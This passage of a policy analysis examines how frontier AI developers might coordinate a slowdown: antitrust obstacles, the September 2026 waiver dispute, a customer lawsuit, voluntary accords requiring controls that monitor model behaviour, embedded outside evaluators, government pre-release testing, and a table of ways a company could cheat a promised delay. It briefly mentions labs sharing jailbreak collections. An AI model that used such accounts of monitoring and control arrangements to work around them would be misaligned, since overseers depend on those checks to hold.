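Legislation avoids both problems. If a law requires every developer to delay, nobody has to trust a rival's promise and the government can punish cheating. In November 2026 Amodei outlined a law that would include limits on the pace of development and announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. Neither the law nor those steps would require an agreement between competitors. In September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House and promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times'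 *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, so a company could not say that the law had forced it to act.

### Protection for sharing threat data

Companies have much clearer permission to share information about attacks than to agree to wait. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce the Sherman Act, said in a joint statement on cybersecurity that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack and ways to block it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate release dates, output or the pace of development.

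The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by creating an exemption from antitrust law. Private companies may exchange "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure", or help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a threat, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The Act's definition of an indicator includes a security vulnerability, so AI developers could use the exemption to compare undisclosed flaws and remove duplicates before reporting them to maintainers. The Act does not permit price-fixing or exchanges about future competitive plans, so developers could not rely on it to discuss when each would launch its next model.

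The Act that contains the exemption expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November through a temporary spending law. Companies that rely on the exemption therefore have to check that it is in force when they share data. If it lapses, the 2014 statement still describes how the two agencies view such sharing, but it cannot stop a private lawsuit as the exemption can.

Congress has considered broader protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a limited exemption for sharing data on cyberattacks, biological threats and Chinese espionage, and the proposal had reportedly gone into a defence bill by September 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption for sharing information or assistance to reduce the risks of advanced AI models, and Felstead supports the draft.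 Both exemptions would mainly help developers warn each other. A promise to delay could arguably count as "assistance" under the institute's draft, but it would be safer for Congress to say so directly.

### The waiver dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

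OpenAI disagreed. Two days later Sam Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then revealed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Business Today reports that Lehane thought the three companies did not need a waiver. He compared their work to the long-standing cooperation on safety among airlines and aircraft makers, which still compete for customers.

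Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because companies might be allowed to discuss safety without a waiver but need one to agree on limits to the pace of development. The aviation comparison supports only the claim about discussing safety, since airlines can share accident data without agreeing on how many seats to sell.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest developers of using fear to gain control of the industry. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* calls their plan "a cartel by any other name". Gomez's main example is credit rating, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms in 1975 without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

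Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, but the example shows a real danger in letting them choose the official evaluators or write the tests. It is less relevant to a temporary delay, because Cohere would gain time to catch up if only the largest developers had to wait. Gomez has more reason to worry if those developers also write rules that smaller companies must obey.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had a similar concern. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his personal opinion that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are seeking barriers against new competitors. Two former officials, Lina Khan of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, also saw no need for special treatment. Kanter said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security,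 according to Mondaq. These comments leave open whether a joint delay counts as legitimate cooperation.

The request also seems to have grown. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

### Customers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September four paying customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies reduced the value of AI subscriptions by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports and uses no leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The customers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other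 executives' supportive replies as acceptance. They also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026) reports that the customers do not object to one company slowing down for safety reasons, or to companies asking the government for an exemption. That makes it awkward for them to rely on the waiver request, which they accept Anthropic was entitled to make. Altman publicly agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit outside evaluators, but he set no date or limit on OpenAI's products. The customers would need to show that the companies had agreed to do more than express the same opinion. They would also have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged agreement.

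Even a weak case can discourage developers from making a clearer agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court finds that 10 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year. Their loss is $240 million, and US antitrust law triples it to $720 million. If the developers think they have a 5% chance of losing, the expected cost is $36 million, plus legal fees. Companies of this size could afford that, but it adds to the cost of waiting.

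### What the authorities have clarified

US companies have had no general federal guidelines on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines. Those included "safety zones", such as one for companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, but leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify. The agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had not published a replacement by the summer, according to AI Central. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, Mondaq notes.

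Companies can also ask the department for a business review letter on whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The department had resumed issuing these letters by August, according to *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026). Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust work, said in September that any leading AI developer with a concern "would get a meeting". But neither a letter nor new guidelines would bind state attorneys general or private customers, who can bring their own cases.

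Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union likewise bans agreements that restrict competition. The authorities do not need to prove a formal agreement. Coordinated conduct or an exchange of information can be enough, as a senior Commission official said of pricing software, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The treaty offers a clearer route to an exemption than the Sherman Act does. To qualify, companies must show that the restriction brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, is indispensable and does not eliminate competition. The last condition would be hard to meet if a delay worked only when every leading developer joined.

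### The law, or fear of the law?

Competition law has not prevented milder forms of cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. In 2026 they worked with Google against Chinese companies that were copying their models, as Bloomberg reported. The Justice Department's acting antitrust head, when asked about that work, said only that the department monitored such matters, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The competition lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Competition law is therefore a poor reason for developers not to share information about flaws or agree on tests.

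The fear of competition law does have a sound legal basis when developers make a private, binding agreement to delay. No court has ruled on such an agreement between AI developers, so it isn't certain to be illegal. But it looks like an output limit, and the Supreme Court has already rejected a similar safety defence. A careful lawyer would advise against signing it, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutes offer only partial protection.

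Official guidance could help most with the shared auditor, because small changes in its design might decide how a court treats it. Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific version, including its tests, time limits and rules for admitting smaller companies. A favourable letter would not protect them from customers' lawsuits, but if the department refused one, Congress would learn exactly what a narrow exemption needed to cover.

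## What do existing pledges, joint bodies and government measures require?

In the main joint pledges they signed in 2026, AI developers promised to share warnings, check their own controls or let outsiders test their models. None of these pledges sets a minimum wait before a model goes on sale. The table shows how the main arrangements stood in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who joined | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
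|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | To share information about threats, voluntarily | Not public | Not public |
| Open letter on cyber-defence, 27 August | More than 150 organisations | General support for faster defence | Nobody | Nothing |
| White House accord, 29 September | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight | The auditor and a board committee | No set penalty |
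| Outside assessors, October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for assessors inside the company | The assessors | They can publish what they find |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Some outside testing, early warnings and ways to shut systems down | Unclear | Unclear |

### Sharing warnings among competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI developers support, began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Twenty months later, its members signed an agreement on how to do this. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, such as ways around their safeguards, and attempts to break into or manipulate a model. It also covers new abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattacks.

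By February 2026, members had exchanged details of security flaws and collections of jailbreaks and used them to improve their models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says that in April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also used the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that were copying their models. This sharing goes further than most of the reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined. But a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The Cyber Threat Alliance, by contrast, openly requires its members to contribute.

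Warnings about new abilities could help competitors hold back together. A developer that learns of a rival's exploit-writing model can test its own models for the same skill and prepare safeguards. But it also learns how close it is to the leader, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, knowing this makes teams less careful. Members have not said that a warning obliges anyone to wait.

The Forum's director told Congress in June that the cyber abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 fit a long trend and should not have been a surprise (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). If so, developers could agree on how to handle the next jump in cyber abilities before any of them has a more capable model to sell.

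In late July, Nvidia, Microsoft and 38 other companies founded a larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance (Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). It had more than 120 members by 4 August (SiliconANGLE (2026), *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*). The alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange to share information about threats (Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

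On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signers later numbered more than 150, including Google, major banks and Hugging Face, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. In the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they ask AI developers to give defenders access to models, money, training and practical help. They also ask for private disclosure of flaws and for verified fixes, but the letter specifies no amounts, dates or checks for any of these requests.

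The letter's signers wrote that defenders had a "limited window", but they proposed only to use it better, and none offered to lengthen it by holding a model back. OpenAI's public release of GPT-6 Astra a week later was consistent with the letter. Anthropic opened its access programme to applicants in October, which is the kind of help the signers wanted, but it had already mentioned the programme in April.

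### From a call to slow down to a list of deadlines

Within nine hours on 12 September, the heads of four rival developers endorsed slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay that led to the dispute over an antitrust waiver. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) replied "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, then added their support (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

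They did not define "slow". Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the replies Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to anything. A developer that intended to race could have made the same statements, so the statements gave rivals little assurance. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

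At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training and paused general releases of new frontier models on its own. But by early December, the four companies had announced no common pace or waiting period.

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

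1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its cyber abilities, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

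The accord also states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*). That principle does not require one developer to wait for another. The companies agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards, but Trump described the accord as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

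The signers accepted their first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to hold its first board review, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). A company could therefore meet every December deadline before anyone has audited a model.

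Breaking the accord may still carry a legal penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one might face a case. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions this route but points out that nobody has defined when a control is "robust" or what sanction would follow. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, which could make enforcement quicker or more political.

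### Auditors and assessors inside the companies

Companies choose their own auditors under the accord. The Cato Institute welcomes this because a government licensing system would be slower and less flexible. But a company can choose an auditor that asks fewer questions. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

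Amodei proposed a closer form of inspection in September. Outside evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops to watch safety work as it happened, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October that six people from the evaluator METR had this access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

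OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, admitting METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", these arrangements may already satisfy part of it.

Anthropic compared its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a regulator backs those examiners and can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only report, and Anthropic kept many details out of its November review. Still, METR now works inside both companies and might notice if one were breaking a promise that the other was keeping.

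### A standards body with or without a regulator

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a body that would test advanced models before release. Industry would fund it, independent experts would staff it and the government would oversee it, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

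Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight but then planned their own standards authority, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026). They had not announced a launch by early December.

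Leaving out the government removes much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most stockbrokers to join it, so a broker that FINRA expels loses its business. An AI developer could leave a private authority and keep selling its models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea, so at least one large developer might not join.

### International declarations

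In an earlier pledge, made in 2024, 16 companies agreed not to develop or deploy models if they could not sufficiently reduce the risks, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. One signer, Zhipu AI (Z.ai), published the weights of GLM-5.3 two years later, even though simple techniques often got past the model's safeguards. It would be difficult to prove that Z.ai broke the pledge, because the signers promised to publish their own ways of measuring risk.

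The Paris Call of November 2026 has similar gaps. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, but nobody has explained how this would be enforced. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

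Cohere did, although its chief executive had called the largest developers' plans a cartel. A smaller company may object less to common standards if it can help shape them from the start.

Thirty countries have also backed a call for mandatory testing before release and for shared reports of serious incidents. Some of their leaders discussed a pilot reporting scheme in October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. The scheme could include near misses, which airlines already study.

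On 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft endorsed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Under one principle, developers and the companies that use their models share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The principles are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

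### What voluntary bodies can and cannot do

Supporters of voluntary arrangements stress their speed and the developers' expertise. Congress can take several years to pass a law (Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*), while the White House accord went from signature to deadlines in about two months. Developers also know their models better than legislators do, and can revise a test when it becomes too easy for new models.

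Voluntary bodies can be slow, though. The Forum took 20 months to agree to share information, a much smaller sacrifice for its members than delaying a product. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be.

The companies that most need to accept a limit can also decline to join. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new developer reached the frontier without having signed the accord. Courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take time, and smaller companies would have had no part in writing it. Voluntary bodies therefore look best suited to sharing information about threats and designing tests, where a company loses little by taking part. They are weakest where a single competitor can defeat the purpose by not joining, as with an agreed delay.

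### Governments can remove the advantage of going first

A government can change what a developer gains by releasing early. In the earlier two-developer example with *g* at 4, a company that released a week before the agreed date came out 1 ahead. If a fine of more than 1 were certain, early release would be unprofitable, and neither company would have to trust the other.

The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. In May 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, sometimes with safeguards reduced (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026)). An executive order of 2 June led to a framework that lets developers submit a model up to 30 days before public release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare.

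The framework could work as a short common delay if every leading developer used the full 30 days. But none has to, and 30 days is much shorter than the 12-week head start that Landolt and colleagues found best in the simplest version of their game. Officials also keep the details private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported the decision in August, and Goryachev describes the testing threshold as classified. A developer therefore can't be sure its rivals face the same conditions.

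Some smaller developers don't know whether they can submit open-weight models and fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

In June, Amodei proposed replacing voluntary testing with a mandatory system like the one for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, and the government could block a model that failed. He also wanted protection against political favouritism, which soon became an issue for Anthropic.

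### Does uneven treatment help or harm cooperation?

The directive of 12 June used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were not fully available again until 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI was able to update its comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios could not establish why the government treated the two companies differently, but it mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration.

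The government's later request that OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 made the overall treatment less one-sided, although Anthropic had received an order.

A company loses a lot if it alone is held back. With *g* at 4, A loses 6 for each week in which it waits and B sells. Suppose A could warn B about a dangerous ability. The warning would either lead both to wait three weeks, and A would gain 9, or lead the government to stop A alone for three weeks, and A would lose 18. Without the warning, both would release and A would get nothing, so A should warn B only if it thinks the chance of being stopped alone is below one third.

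Uneven treatment can therefore discourage the openness that joint restraint requires. Anthropic had warned more loudly than its rivals about models like Mythos, and other developers may have concluded that it is safer to say less. They may also have become more cautious after seeing that the government could take a model off the market within days. Two months later, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about its delay of Astra. But cooperating with the government out of fear doesn't give a developer more reason to trust its competitors.

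A fair rule can still affect companies unequally. If every model above a published test score had to wait, the leader would usually wait first, and its rivals would face the same rule when they caught up. Because the US framework is secret, outsiders cannot distinguish that kind of rule from favouritism.

### Would a slowdown help China?

ABC News reports that Trump has resisted calls for a coordinated slowdown and that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. In September, Sacks promoted the same argument, that if US companies slow down, competitors that don't share their safety concerns will catch up. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and would face a serious security risk if they went further.

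The objection is strongest against a halt in research. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months (roughly 17 to 30 weeks) behind the leading models in cyber skills. If US developers made no progress for 12 weeks while Chinese developers continued as before, the lead would fall to between 5 and 18 weeks, and a second halt of the same length could end it.

Delaying the sale of a finished model is different because the developer can continue its research. The delay also gives Chinese companies less opportunity to train on the model's answers. The developer loses revenue that could pay for computers, and foreign customers may turn to Chinese models in the meantime, but the delay should affect the US lead much less than slowing research would. The objection to slowing research is therefore not enough to decide whether developers should give defenders a few weeks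 before a general release.

Amodei also hopes for limits that China would accept. The easiest, according to ABC News, would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

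### What outsiders would have to verify

Although a public launch is easy to see, developers could still evade a promise to delay one. The table lists what an assessor would have to check if several developers promised to wait 12 weeks before selling a model with strong cyber abilities.

| Question | How a developer could cheat | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which model has to wait? | Sell a slightly altered version under another name | The same tests on every model the company offers |
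| When did the 12 weeks begin? | Count weeks in which the model was still in training | Dated training records and test results |
| Is this a real delay? | Announce an early launch date that it never meant to keep | Launch plans that the assessor saw beforehand |
| Who is using the model? | Sell it privately to favoured customers | Contracts and access logs |
| Are defenders ready? | Choose whichever measure suits its own launch | Targets for testing and patching, set in advance |

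The rules also have to cover use by the developer's own staff. A company that uses a withheld model to build the next one gives up less than a rival that bars its staff from using its model. Fortune reports that, under the US framework, developers keep submitted models in secure environments, log access in detail and limit their employees' use during the 30 days. Assessors could apply the same controls during a longer delay, but this would slow research as well as sales, which raises the objection about China again.

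Verification also has to be quick. If OpenAI could postpone an assessor's report for three months, its rivals might learn of a broken 12-week promise only after the 12 weeks were over. The assessor could instead tell the other developers each week whether the company was keeping its promise, and publish the evidence later. A yes or no would give rivals the assurance they need in a stag hunt without revealing much about the company's progress. However, if the others were free to stop waiting after a "no", the arrangement would raise the antitrust problem of a shared auditor.

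Detection is useful only if a breach has consequences. Suppose a developer secretly sells its model a week early. If an assessor has a 50% chance of noticing, the penalty must be more than twice the developer's gain to deter the sale. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. By raising the chance of detection, embedded assessors can make a modest fine sufficient. Without a fine, the developer would have to fear at least as large a loss from customers, staff or rivals withdrawing their cooperation.

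Every developer able to end the head start would need to accept these checks, but METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI does not extend to Google, Meta, SpaceX or Z.ai. Assessors could start with a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to wait 12 weeks, but it would need a clause that ends the wait if another developer releases an equally capable model. Assessors would then have to test any rival model within days of its release, so that neither company could use a weaker one as an excuse to stop waiting.
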